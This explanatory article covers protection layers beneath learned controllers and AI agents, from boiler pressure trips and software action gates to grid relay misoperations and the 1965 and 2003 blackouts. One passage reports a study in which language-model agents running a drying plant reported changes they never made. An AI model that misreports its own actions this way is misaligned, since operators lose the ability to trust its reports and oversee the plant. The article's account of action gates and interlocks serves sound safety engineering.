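# Learned controllers under independent protection in power grids, industrial plants and software

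## Controllers, protection layers and the order of authority

Power stations, electricity grids, nuclear reactors and chemical plants have two kinds of automatic system. A control system runs the process continuously, for example by raising output, holding a temperature or following the load. A protection system compares a few measurements with fixed limits and on most days takes no action. When a measurement crosses its limit, the protection system shuts down part of the plant, whatever the control system is commanding.

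Engineers still write most control systems as explicit rules, but they now also build learned controllers, whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error. These include AI agents that issue commands to machines. A learned controller may find a cheaper or cleaner way to run a plant, but nobody can check in advance everything it will do. One response is to put a protection layer beneath it, a separate system with fixed rules that can stop or disconnect the equipment whatever the controller commands. How well this works depends on which system can overrule the other and on what the protection layer can measure. A steam boiler is a simple example that contains all these parts.

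### The boiler

In a low-pressure steam boiler that heats a hospital, a sensor reports the steam pressure. A learned controller uses the reading to calculate how much gas to burn, and a motorised fuel valve, the actuator, carries out the command. The pressure then changes, the sensor reports the new value, and the loop repeats. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop in robots, where each action changes the observations that the next decision depends on.

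Suppose the controller aims for 10 pounds per square inch (psi) above atmospheric pressure. The state rules in the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Low-Pressure Boilers* require the operating control to keep a boiler of this class below 15 psi. They also require a second control, the high-limit control, which shuts off the fuel at a fixed maximum. On the example boiler, this is a pressure switch with a setting of 12 psi. A setting is the threshold (or, on other devices, the time delay) that determines when a protective device acts. The trip is the protective action, in which the switch opens an electrical circuit and a fuel valve closes. A demand is an occasion when the switch should act, such as when someone shuts the steam main while the burner is at full fire. Once the fire is out and the pressure is falling, the boiler is in a safe state, a condition in which it can stay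 without harm.

A pressure switch can trip at a different pressure from the one set on its dial. The *VHA Boiler and Associated Plant Safety Device Testing Manual* (Burch, Dyer and Maples, 2024), written for US veterans' hospitals, therefore has staff create a demand on purpose by closing the main steam valve and firing the boiler until the switch trips. The manual requires two such switches, set to trip at different pressures, both below the pressure at which the mechanical safety valves lift. To test the higher switch, staff must first disable the lower one with a jumper wire. This is a bypass, meaning any route by which a command takes effect without passing the protection layer. A forgotten jumper would leave the boiler running with a disabled switch, so the manual has testers carry a fixed number of jumpers and account for all of them at the end.

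### How a controller learns

According to *Real-Time Boiler Control Optimization with Machine Learning* (2019), industry usually controls burners with a set of PI and PID controllers, whose targets engineers calculate beforehand and then tune on the plant. These controllers are not learned. A PID controller multiplies the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change by one constant each, then adds the results. An engineer can work out from the three constants how the boiler will respond.

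A learned controller has no such short description. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out commands, usually in a simulation, receives a numerical score for the results, and adjusts itself to issue high-scoring commands more often. A language-model agent has learned mainly from text and acts by calling tools, which are small programs that read a sensor or write a new target value. In both cases, the behaviour comes from a large set of numbers that no person wrote, and tests can cover only a small fraction of the situations the controller may meet.

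*DeepThermal* (2021) describes a reinforcement-learning system for boiler combustion at four large Chinese coal plants, where operators consulted its output as they adjusted the combustion themselves. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) reports that the system involved more than 800 sensors and about 100 control variables. Even if each sensor had only two possible readings, 800 sensors would allow more than 10^240 combinations. The review reports gains in combustion efficiency of at most about half a per cent.

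A learned controller's advantage in simulation may not carry over to the real plant. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) examines a learned controller on a research factory's heating network, which has two gas engines that make heat and power and one gas boiler. Over 90 simulated days, the learned controller ran the network for 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 8.8 for the factory's fixed rules. Over three days on the real network, it cost 8.6 cents, compared with 8.3 for the fixed rules, and fell short of the target temperature by 3.5 kelvin, compared with 1.1. The real-world comparison is weak because it covers only three days and the starting conditions differed. Still, the advantage disappeared even though the engineers had calibrated their simulation against the real plant, to within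 about 6 per cent on energy use.

Language models can produce different commands from the same input, because their builders usually put some randomness into the output. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other agencies, makes this point and adds that such models are often opaque. It concludes that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in industrial plants.

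### What "beneath" means

The protection layer sits beneath the controller, meaning closer to the equipment. On the boiler, gas reaches the burner only if an operating valve and a safety shutoff valve are both open. The controller moves the operating valve, while the pressure switch governs the safety valve. Below 12 psi, the controller may operate the burner in any way, even if it swings the flame between low and high, wastes gas or follows a strategy no operator would have chosen. At 12 psi, the switch shuts the safety valve, which ends the controller's authority over the flame. The safety valve stays shut even if the controller keeps commanding full fire, because no wire runs to it from the controller.

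California's rules also require that an electrically operated fuel valve stay open only while it has current, so a cut wire or a power failure shuts off the gas just as the switch does. On burners above a certain size, the safety valve must close within two seconds of losing current. The pipes and wiring set the order of authority on this boiler, so nobody has to decide during an emergency which command takes priority. Where control and protection drive the same actuator, someone has to build that decision into the equipment. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, uses the term command prioritization for choosing which of several conflicting commands an actuator receives.

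A trip also prevents the controller from restarting the burner. After the high-limit control has acted, a person must reset it by hand, and California's rules require the operator to find and correct the cause before relighting the burner. This restriction matters more with a learned controller than with a simple one. If the controller could reset the switch, a trip would only stop the burner until the controller restarted it.

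Protection can only stop equipment, though, so it can shut off a boiler but cannot keep the hospital heated. Some plants therefore add a simpler, trusted backup controller that takes over near a limit. On the heating network that Lademann and colleagues studied, the old fixed rules take over when a storage temperature leaves its permitted range, and the learned controller resumes once the temperature recovers.

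Industry draws the same line between control and protection in its definitions. EEMUA's *Basic Process Control System* entry defines such a system as one that makes the process operate in the desired manner and performs no safety function for which anyone claims even the lowest formal grade of reliability. Control Global's *The evolution of plant automation* concedes that digital control systems have become far more robust than their predecessors, and denies that this makes them fit to do both jobs. In practice the separation comes in degrees:

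- Burch and colleagues forbid any signal used in process control from serving as an input to a safety system, and they want the safety control in an enclosure with no other kind of control in it.
- Washington Administrative Code's *WAC 296-104-301 Installation* asks, for boilers without a constant attendant, that one of the two devices that cut the fuel at low water be independent of the controller that feeds the water.
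- North Carolina Department of Labor's *High Limit Controls* (2005) requires two pressure or temperature controls on each automatically fired boiler, but lets one of the two be the operating control.

### From a pressure switch to a software check

The simplest protection layer is a hard-wired trip, which consists of a switch, a circuit and a valve and runs no software. It compares one measurement with one setting. A technician can test a boiler's pressure trip completely by raising the pressure. But a pressure switch does not detect low water, which Burch and colleagues estimate causes about half of all boiler incidents. Boilers therefore have separate trips for water level, fuel pressure, flame and air.

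A programmable safety system replaces some of that wiring with a separate computer that runs a fixed program. It can handle sequences and combinations, which matter when lighting a burner. Air must first sweep leftover gas out of the furnace, and the flame must then appear within seconds or the fuel shuts off again. The UFGS, specifications for US government building projects, allow either relays or a programmable controller for burner safety logic, but still call for a high-pressure switch in addition to the operating controls. The program adds flexibility but can contain errors, and somebody has to control who may change it.

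A software check is more flexible again. It usually takes the form of an action gate, which stands outside the controller and approves, alters or rejects each command before it takes effect. One of the plainest appears in *From Data to Valves* (2026), where a learned controller chooses the position of a heating and cooling valve, from 0 to 100 per cent open, every five minutes. A few lines of code limit each move to 10 points:

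new position = old position + (requested position − old position, cut to between −10 and +10)

A second limit keeps the result between 0 and 100. The valve needs ten steps, most of an hour, to go from shut to fully open, whatever the controller requests.

Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, put a gate with more checks between language-model agents and a working air-drying plant. For each command, the gate checked whether the agent was allowed to change that item, whether the value was in the permitted range, whether a person had recently intervened, and whether the change was too large or too soon after the last one. Over 14 runs, it refused 25 of the agents' 61 commands. Fifteen of those named an item that the run did not allow, and nine would have exceeded a limit on total change. The agents still brought the plant into its target band in 12 runs. The refusal count overstates the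 agents' bad judgment, because nobody had told them which item they could change and they had to find out by being refused. More worryingly, in at least four runs the agents reported changes they had never made, so the reliable record was the gate's own log.

Designers of such systems tend to keep safety limits out of the agent. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), an agent runs a coating machine but has no safety logic of its own. The limits are in the control software, on the same path that serves the human operators' panels. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) likewise advises against relying on the agent to enforce physical safety boundaries, and it keeps an immediate override for the operator.

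A gate needs more information than a switch does. The command "Raise the burner to 80 per cent" is harmless when steam is flowing and dangerous when the main is shut. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, tested four fairly small language models as judges of industrial commands, using 15 pairs in which the same command was safe in one machine state and unsafe in another. Without the state, no model got more than one pair right, and those few successes were chance. With the state, the models got between 0 and 13 pairs right. A program that applied the rules got all 15, as expected, because the same rules had defined the right answers. The test is small, but a check that receives only the text must, as a matter of logic, give both cases the same answer.

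Even with better information, an action gate of this kind acts only when a command arrives. If someone closes the steam main while the burner holds a steady fire, the pressure climbs and there is no new command to refuse. The pressure switch responds to pressure, whatever caused it. A gate is therefore a poor substitute for a trip, however good its rules, and Taukoor and colleagues assume working hardware interlocks underneath theirs.

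### What has to be proved, and what may go wrong

This arrangement is attractive because engineers need to prove only the small layer sound. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain the reasoning in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, which covers aircraft and other machines where a small verified mechanism filters the commands of an unverified controller. If the mechanism is sound, the system stays safe whichever controller it uses. A more complex controller does not make the proof harder, and engineers need not repeat the proof when they change the controller. The hospital could retrain its burner controller every week without changing the pressure switch.

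The proof has to cover more than the limit itself. Hobbs and colleagues separate the states that break no limit now from the smaller set of states from which the system can avoid ever breaking one. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has hit nothing yet, but it can't stop in time, so it belongs only to the larger set. A boiler can't stop instantly either, because the valve takes time to close and hot metal goes on making steam after the fire is out. The setting therefore has to be below the pressure the vessel can bear, with enough margin for the worst the controller could do. California's rule for relief valves works this way. Their combined capacity must hold a steam boiler's pressure within 5 psi of its permitted maximum with the burner at full capacity, however the burner is normally run.

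Hobbs and colleagues caution that the mechanism should increase confidence in safety but does not replace the need for some confidence in the controller. Their guarantees also no longer hold when the real machine differs too much from the mathematical model behind them.

Even a well-designed protection layer can fall short in three ways. First, it may fail to trip when it should or trip when nothing is wrong, and a needless trip in January leaves the hospital without heat. Second, it may share the controller's errors. Burch and colleagues warn that one blockage can disable both low-water cutoffs if they share the same piping. Third, some harms can't be checked against an agreed, measurable limit the way steam pressure can. The coating machine can satisfy every interlock and still produce a useless mirror, because its safety layer contains no model of the coating process, so its builders have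 to judge the mirror separately. Similarly, an AI agent may delete the wrong files without crossing any threshold that an instrument could read.

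## Dependability and security, the two ways protection can fail

The boiler's pressure switch can fail by leaving the burner on at 13 psi or by shutting it off at 9 psi. The best records of both errors come from power grids, because North American grid companies must review the trips of their high-voltage protection and identify the incorrect ones.

In a power grid, the protection layer uses relays to detect faults, which are short circuits such as when a line touches a tree. A relay measures current and voltage and signals a circuit breaker to open when the readings indicate a fault. Each relay protects one zone, such as a line or transformer, and should not respond to faults elsewhere, which other relays handle.

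*Using Fault Tree Analysis to Evaluate Protection Scheme Redundancy* (Sandoval, Ventura Santana and colleagues, 2010) defines reliability as the ability of an item to perform its required function under stated conditions for a stated time. For protection, it divides reliability into dependability and security. Dependability is the ability to always clear a fault inside the zone. Security, which here has nothing to do with attackers, is the ability to never trip for a fault outside the zone or when there is no fault. No real relay achieves either perfectly, so engineers speak of more or less of each. A relay with its trip wire cut would be perfectly secure but would clear no faults, while one that tripped at every flicker would be perfectly dependable but would often trip without a fault.

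Industry rules use the same two terms. *Line Protection* (Schweitzer, Whitehead and colleagues, 2010) reports that the operating guide of ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, gives dependability and security equal emphasis. The continent-wide standard, PRC-004, bases its definition of a misoperation on the principle that protection should operate "dependably and securely".

### What counts as a misoperation

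PRC-004, *Protection System Misoperation Identification and Correction*, is a standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces the rules for the high-voltage grid. The standard defines six categories of misoperation. Protection can fail to trip, trip too slowly or trip needlessly, and each of these can happen during a fault or in some other abnormal condition, such as a swing of power between groups of generators. After a breaker opens, its owner has 120 days to determine whether protection misoperated. Once the owner finds a cause, it has another 60 days to plan a correction or explain why none would help.

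The standard treats all the protection on a piece of equipment as a unit. If one of a transformer's two relays fails and the other trips, that is not a misoperation. A slow trip counts only if the delay caused other equipment's protection to operate. In one of NERC's examples, both of a line's fast protection systems fail during a fault, but a slower relay clears the fault before anything else trips, so the event is not a misoperation. The count leaves out component failures that a second device compensated for. It also leaves out trips that technicians cause while working on site, and jammed breakers, since the standard treats a breaker's mechanism as separate from the protection that commands it.

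A relay can also trip correctly because another one was late. For example, a short circuit occurs at a generator whose protection has too long a time delay, so the relay on a nearby line trips as well. Only the generator's protection has misoperated. The line's relay correctly acted as a backup, even though it disconnected a healthy line.

### Where to put the threshold

The two abilities conflict because faults and harmless disturbances can produce the same readings. A fault through a poor conductor may draw only a little current, while switching on a transformer can cause a large surge. Lowering a relay's setting makes it catch more weak faults but also trip on more harmless surges. *Dependability Versus Security* (Pond, Lu and Mack, 2009) reports that a sensitive ground-fault relay set at half an ampere can respond to a fault 1,000 miles away on lines of 230 kilovolts and above. Many utilities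 accept the risk of unwanted trips because such a relay also quickly clears weak faults on the line it guards.

The sensible setting depends on the odds of a real fault and on the cost of each error. Let *p* be the probability that a given reading comes from a real fault. Let C(miss) be the cost of leaving a fault connected, and C(false) the cost of a needless trip. Tripping is the better choice on average when

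p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false)

which is the same as

p > C(false) / (C(false) + C(miss)).

The relay should be set to trip at the reading where the expected harm from missing a fault equals the expected harm from tripping needlessly. If a missed fault does 20 times as much harm as a needless trip, the relay should trip whenever *p*, the probability of a fault, exceeds 1/21, or just under 5 per cent. This setting is right even though most trips on borderline readings will be needless.

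The probability *p* depends on both the reading and how common real faults are. Suppose that one disturbance in 100 is a real fault, and that faults are ten times as likely as harmless disturbances to produce a certain reading. The odds of a fault are then 10 to 99, so *p* is about 9 per cent. If real faults were ten times rarer, the same reading would give a *p* of about 1 per cent, and the relay in the example should not trip.

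A learned controller can make a protective switch less secure even if nobody changes the switch's setting, because the way a machine runs affects how often harmless readings come near the limit. Suppose the boiler's old controller kept the pressure within half a psi of its target of 10. A reading of 12 then almost always meant trouble. A learned controller might save gas by letting the pressure drift up to 11.8, and small errors in the switch would then shut the boiler down on ordinary days. Raising the setting would prevent these shutdowns, but the vessel can withstand no more pressure than before, so it is better to keep the controller further from the limit.

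Sandoval and colleagues explain that engineers have traditionally favoured dependability because they assumed that leaving a fault connected endangers the grid more than losing a healthy line. On a grid running close to its limits, however, losing one heavily loaded line or large generator can start a chain of further trips, so C(false) is much higher and the best setting moves towards security.

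Engineers rarely calculate any of this. Schweitzer and colleagues cite the engineer Paul Anderson's view that reliable protection has always come from the judgment of experienced designers rather than from reliability mathematics. The consequences of an error are also hard to estimate, since the same needless trip may go unnoticed in April and black out a city in August. The inequality is more useful for showing which way to move a setting than for calculating its value.

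### One relay, two or three

Adding relays shifts the balance without changing any setting. Suppose each relay misses 1 per cent of faults and falsely trips on 1 per cent of harmless disturbances, and that the relays make their errors independently. If either of two relays can open the breaker, a fault goes uncleared only when both miss it:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01 per cent

A false trip, however, needs only one mistaken relay:

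1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99 per cent

If both relays must agree, the two figures change places. With three relays and a majority vote, an error of either kind needs at least two mistaken relays:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03 per cent

The last two columns of the table apply these rates to 10,000 disturbances, 100 of which are real faults.

| Arrangement | Faults missed | False trips | Missed faults | Needless trips |
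|---|---|---|---|---|
| One relay | 1% | 1% | 1 | 99 |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 1.99% | 0.01 | 197 |
| Both of two | 1.99% | 0.01% | 2 | 1 |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.03 | 3 |

On these figures, "either of two" is better than "both of two" only if a missed fault is more than 99 times as bad as a needless trip. Two-of-three voting is better than the other two schemes if a missed fault is between one and about 9,800 times as bad. That range is wide enough to make voting look like the obvious choice.

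Most protection nevertheless uses the either-of-two arrangement. According to Sandoval and colleagues, voting appears mainly in schemes that cover a wide area, where a needless trip could be devastating. Full voting needs three relays, each with its own sensors, battery and communication channel, which is expensive, and relays that share these parts can fail together. The relays also need similar sensitivities, or fewer than two may respond to a weak fault.

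The larger difficulty is that voting assumes relays fail independently. Schweitzer and colleagues write that wrong settings and design errors are the most frequent causes of duplicate relays failing together, and three relays with the same wrong setting will all vote for the wrong action. They describe a study that investigated every misoperation at one utility over 18 months. Only one of the 79 came from a relay that failed for no discoverable reason, and they conclude that this does not justify a wholesale change to voting. One utility's record is weak evidence for a general rule, but the argument is consistent with the wider statistics on what causes misoperations.

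Careful testing can make protection much more dependable without adding a relay. Sandoval and colleagues estimated that a transformer's protection, with one relay and no spares, would be unable to clear a fault for 0.18 per cent of the time, or about 16 hours a year. Thorough testing before the equipment went into service reduced the estimate to about 7 hours. When they duplicated the protection, almost all the remaining risk came from the breakers, because a second relay can't clear a fault if the breaker it commands is stuck. The inputs are approximate, so the hours are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

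### Blocking and permissive schemes

Relays at the two ends of a line often exchange signals, and the meaning of the signal determines which way the scheme errs. On a line between substations A and B, the relay at A cannot locate a fault exactly, so engineers set it to reach 120 to 150 per cent of the line's length, measured electrically. This setting covers the whole line, but the relay also responds to faults just beyond B. The relay at B can distinguish these from faults on the line, because a fault on the line is in front of it and a fault beyond B is behind it.

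In a permissive scheme, B sends a signal when it detects a fault in front of it. A trips only if it has detected a fault and received B's signal. In a blocking scheme, B sends a signal when it detects a fault behind it. A waits three-quarters of a cycle to two cycles (about 13 to 33 milliseconds on a 60-hertz grid), then trips unless the blocking signal has arrived.

If the communication channel fails, the permissive scheme does not trip quickly, and a fault on the line stays connected until slower protection clears it. The blocking scheme still trips for every fault on the line, but it also trips for faults beyond B. Pond and colleagues therefore describe blocking as leaning much more towards dependability than security. In an example of this weaker security from PRC-004, someone has left a signal transmitter switched off, so no blocking signal goes out when a fault occurs on another line,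 and a healthy line trips.

One reason to accept this risk is that the signal often travels along the power line itself, where a fault may stop it. A permissive scheme could then lose the signal just when it needs it to trip, while a blocking scheme needs the signal only when the fault is somewhere else. A compromise called unblocking sends a continuous guard signal. IEEE (2010), the engineers' professional body, describes it in a draft glossary as a permissive scheme in which the relay may trip for a short time after losing the channel, typically 150 to 300 milliseconds. During that time the scheme treats the lost signal as a sign of a fault, and afterwards as a sign of a broken channel.

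The builder of an action gate for a learned controller must similarly choose whether commands stop or pass unchecked when the gate crashes. Stopping them is the cautious option only if the equipment can safely stay in its current state.

### A cycle of corrections

Pond and Lu of the utility National Grid, and Mack of the relay maker Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories (SEL), describe a cycle familiar to utilities. A relay fails to trip, so engineers make it more sensitive. After several years without incident, the line trips needlessly. The engineers are then inclined to undo the earlier change, which makes another failure to trip more likely. Each correction responds to the latest error, although a single event is little evidence of how often either kind of error occurs.

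Their account of permissive schemes includes an example of this. In the plain scheme, if B's end of the line supplies little current, the relay there may not detect the fault and so never send permission. Engineers added an echo, in which B returns A's own signal unless B detects a fault behind it. This lets A trip for faults that B cannot detect, but B's failure to detect anything now counts as permission. In Massachusetts, an error in a current sensor upset the coordination between very sensitive relays and caused a needless trip. Some utilities have since switched the echo off, which leaves some lines relying on slower backup protection for certain faults.

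Pond and colleagues argue that modern relays, which are small computers, can provide both dependability and security "without compromising either". They also complain that utilities usually copy the settings of their old electromechanical relays into the new ones and so gain nothing. Among their proposals are these:

- B echoes the signal only if the voltage has also dropped, as it would in a real fault.
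- The most sensitive elements wait 5 to 7 cycles, about a tenth of a second, while the others trip at once.
- The element that blocks a trip is more sensitive than the one that causes it, for example by a factor of three to five.
- The relays switch between permissive and blocking schemes as conditions on the grid change.

The voltage check is the best evidence for the paper's argument. It adds a second measurement, which helps to distinguish faults from disturbances that produce similar current readings. An echo with the check can be more secure than a plain echo and more dependable than no echo. The other proposals still trade dependability against security. The paper calls the delayed scheme a middle ground and concedes that making the tripping element less sensitive limits the faults it can detect. Better information reduces the overlap between faults and harmless disturbances, but someone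 still has to set a threshold within the overlap that remains.

The extra logic also gives engineers more chances to make mistakes. Schweitzer and colleagues, who work for the same manufacturer as Mack, acknowledge that computerised relays have moved complexity from panels and wiring into settings, logic and communication, often with little documentation.

### How often protection misoperates

NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) counted 1,085 misoperations in 19,370 operations of high-voltage protection during 2024, a rate of 5.6 per cent. In 2020 there were 1,170 in 18,296, or 6.4 per cent. The 2024 count was the lowest in the five years, and the fall in the rate was statistically significant. The continent's six regions differed widely in 2024:

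| Region | Misoperations | Operations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas (Texas RE) | 106 | 2,460 | 4.3% |
| Southeast (SERC) | 250 | 5,703 | 4.4% |
| West (WECC) | 213 | 4,698 | 4.5% |
| Upper Midwest and plains (MRO) | 191 | 3,107 | 6.1% |
| Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic (RF) | 134 | 1,843 | 7.3% |
| Northeast (NPCC) | 191 | 1,559 | 12.3% |

Newer figures exist for some regions. WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026) reports 53 misoperations in 1,223 operations (4.3 per cent) for the last quarter of 2025. Bernhagen, in *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*, calls MRO's 2024 rate of nearly 6 per cent its lowest in six years and projects a similar rate for 2025. Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026) reports that the Texas rate rose from 4.6 per cent in 2024, by Texas RE's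 own calculation, to 6.0 per cent in 2025.

The denominator of these percentages is the number of times protection operated, so it leaves out the harmless disturbances during which relays correctly did nothing. A rate of 5 per cent therefore does not mean that a relay has a 5 per cent chance of failing on a demand, or of tripping when a disturbance is harmless. The rate can also rise because there are fewer faults, and so fewer correct trips. In the Northeast, operations fell from 1,752 to 1,559 between 2023 and 2024, while misoperations rose from 145 to 191. NERC suggests that milder conditions and better tree-trimming reduced the number of faults. The rate would have risen from 8.3 to 9.3 per cent even if misoperations had stayed at 145.

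Most misoperations are needless trips. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS*, a study for the US Department of Energy, found that they were by far the most common category in NERC's data. At the utility with 79 misoperations in just over 1,400 operations, false trips outnumbered failures to trip by about five to one. In the West, only six of the 53 misoperations in the last quarter of 2025 were failures to trip or slow trips during a fault, and WECC considered even six unusually high.

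Needless trips can outnumber missed faults even if relays are not too sensitive. The single relay in the voting example was equally good at both tasks and still made 99 needless trips for each missed fault, because harmless disturbances were 99 times as common. The errors also differ in severity. WECC explains that a failure to trip or a slow trip leaves the fault on the system longer than the design allows, until more distant protection clears it. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025), which covers the Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic, describes a 2024 case in which protection failed to trip a generator during a fault and could have left it damaged. The case scored 0.94 on an impact scale with a maximum of 1. An error left by staff who had worked on the equipment caused the failure.

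Needless trips can still do serious harm when the grid is already under strain. RTO Insider's *IESO Reliability Compliance Plan Focuses on CIP, Modeling, IBRs* (2026) reports that misoperations were involved in 34 of the 60 transmission-related events that NERC recorded in 2024, and in 46 of 70 the year before. The 2024 share, 57 per cent, is large given that only about one operation in 18 is a misoperation, though misoperations did not necessarily cause each event.

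### Why it misoperates

People cause more of these errors than failed components do, at least in western North America. WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) attributes 57 per cent of that year's misoperations to human error in settings, logic, design and site work, and 32 per cent to failed components. Incorrect settings alone caused 41 per cent, and relay failures 14 per cent. Misoperations caused by incorrect settings rose from 55 in 2023 to 88 in 2024, even as the overall rate fell. WECC suggests that unfamiliar new relays and the loss of experienced staff may be responsible.

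All 104 of the West's errors in settings, logic and design in 2024 involved computerised relays. However, WECC points out that such relays are now used almost everywhere and that nearly all new installations have them. Without a count of the older relays still in service, the figure cannot show which type is more prone to error.

The causes of misoperations vary by region. ReliabilityFirst attributes 39 per cent of the misoperations in its region between 2020 and 2024 to human performance and 44 per cent to equipment. The region's total fell from 277 in 2016 to 133 in 2024. In Texas, errors in settings, logic and design caused about a quarter of the misoperations in 2025. A further 17 per cent had no known cause, which is a particular worry because nobody can correct a problem without identifying it.

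Many of these misoperations therefore have little to do with the choice between dependability and security. Entering a setting in the wrong relay or leaving a test switch open reduces one without improving the other. A second check of the work can reduce both kinds of error without requiring engineers to rethink where the threshold belongs.

A NERC working group is preparing its first annual analysis of misoperations, which it aims to publish by the end of 2026 (Ndusorouwa, 2026, *NERC SPCWG Activities Report to ERCOT SPWG*). The analysis covers 2025 and concentrates on incorrect settings and relay failures. The group is also writing a short paper on AI in protection, and has discussed research by EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, on an AI tool that reads substation diagrams and develops relay settings. Such a tool might catch some of the mistakes people now make. It would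 also let a learned system choose the protection layer's thresholds, so an engineer would need to check its settings as independently as a colleague's.

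## Protection in blackout inquiries from 1965 to 2011

Misoperation statistics cover thousands of mostly minor events, while blackout inquiries examine a few disasters in much more detail. In several of those disasters, the decisive trip came from a relay in good working order.

### The Beck plant, 1965

On the evening of 9 November 1965, about 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power, some for 13 hours. The Federal Power Commission (1965), the US regulator, investigated on White House orders and traced the blackout to the Sir Adam Beck No. 2 hydroelectric plant on the Ontario side of the Niagara River. Five 230-kilovolt lines carried power north from the plant towards Toronto. At 5:16 pm, a backup relay disconnected one of them because the line was carrying more power than the relay's setting allowed.

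The setting dated from January 1963. In 1956, a circuit breaker had failed to open during a fault, and Beck had lost all its generation. Ontario Hydro, the plant's owner, later reviewed its backup protection and modified the relays to detect faults beyond the next switching point. A relay has to be sensitive to detect such distant faults, so the engineers set these to trip at about 375 megawatts (MW), well below what each line could carry. Each line carried far less than 375 MW in 1963, so the setting caused no trouble.

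By late 1965, the flow had increased because the winter peak was approaching and emergency outages at a new steam plant had made Ontario import more power from the United States. The average flow on the first line to trip had reached 356 MW, 5 per cent below the 375 MW setting, and an ordinary fluctuation was enough to exceed it. If all five lines were carrying 356 MW, losing one would have raised the flow on each of the others to 445 MW. The other four tripped within about two and a half seconds. About 1,500 MW that had been supplying Ontario then surged into New York State, and the grid there broke apart. Ontario Hydro told the commission that its operators had not known about the setting.

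The investigators needed six days to find the relay. A short circuit or an exploded transformer would have left physical evidence, but each company had inspected its equipment and found nothing faulty. The investigators worked backwards from the companies' recording charts and found that only a sudden reversal of power at Niagara fitted them.

The history of this setting fits the cycle of corrections that Pond and colleagues describe. It also shows how much protection depends on which events engineers have considered. At a plant on the St Lawrence River, engineers had planned for the loss of the lines to Canada. When those lines were lost, automatic equipment shut down five of the plant's 16 generators, and the rest kept supplying nearby factories. Nobody had planned for Beck to lose all five northern lines at once.

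### How heavy load can look like a fault

The most common protective device on transmission lines is the distance relay, which continually divides the voltage by the current:

Z = V / I

The result, Z, is the apparent impedance, measured in ohms. During a fault, the current is high and the voltage is low, so Z is small. Z also indicates how far away the fault is, because a line's impedance grows with its length. A 345-kilovolt line typically has an impedance of about 0.6 ohms per mile, so a fault 50 miles away gives a reading of about 30 ohms.

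The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes the relay as three relays in one, each covering a different zone:

- Zone 1 covers the nearest 80 per cent of the line and trips without delay. It stops short of the far end because the relay can't tell a fault just inside that end from one just beyond it.
- Zone 2 covers the whole line and a little more, and trips after a slight delay.
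- Zone 3 reaches well beyond the line and waits one or two seconds, so that closer protection can act first. It provides a backup in case another relay or breaker fails.

Suppose a 50-mile line, with an impedance of 30 ohms, leads to an 80-mile line with an impedance of 48 ohms. Zone 3 must reach at least 78 ohms to cover both, and the engineers choose 100 ohms to leave a margin. On a 345-kilovolt line, the voltage between one conductor and the ground is 345 divided by the square root of 3, or about 199 kilovolts. At an ordinary load of 1,000 amperes, the relay therefore calculates

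Z = 199,000 / 1,000 = 199 ohms,

which is far outside zone 3. Now suppose that neighbouring lines trip, so that the current rises to 3,000 amperes and the voltage falls to 90 per cent of normal:

Z = 0.9 × 199,000 / 3,000 ≈ 60 ohms.

A fault 100 miles away would give the same figure. If the reading lasts longer than the time delay, zone 3 can disconnect an overloaded line that has no fault.

Real relays also use the phase angle, which measures how far the current lags behind the voltage. The lag is large during a fault, perhaps 80 degrees, and usually much smaller under ordinary load. A common design trips when

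Z < reach × cos(fault angle − measured angle).

When the current lags by 15 degrees, a relay with a reach of 100 ohms and a fault angle of 80 degrees trips only if Z is below 42 ohms, so an overloaded line at 60 ohms stays connected. If the lag grows to 30 degrees, the threshold rises to 64 ohms and the relay trips the line at the same 60 ohms. The lag grows when a line carries more reactive power, which sustains electric and magnetic fields but does no useful work. On a grid in trouble, the current and the reactive flow often rise while the voltage falls, and all three changes bring the relay closer to tripping.

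### 14 August 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 affected about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario and cut off 61,800 MW of load. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the US cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

The blackout began in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy had lost its control-room alarms at 14:14 without its operators realising. From 15:05, three of its 345-kilovolt lines touched trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too close. These were real faults, and the relays correctly disconnected the lines. The power moved to the remaining lines, including smaller ones that soon began to fail too.

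At 16:05:57, the 345-kilovolt line between Sammis and Star tripped without a fault or a major power swing. The line was loaded above its emergency rating at reduced voltage, and its reactive flow was almost ten times higher than earlier in the day, so the apparent impedance fell inside zone 3, as in the worked example. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that "the relay operated as it was designed to do".

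That trip cut the last 345-kilovolt path into northern Ohio from the south-east. In less than five minutes, another 13 important lines tripped on zone 3 relays, or on zone 2 relays set to behave like zone 3. Some of these zone 2 relays, in Michigan, overreached their lines by more than 200 per cent and had no intentional delay. Each trip pushed more power onto the remaining lines. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

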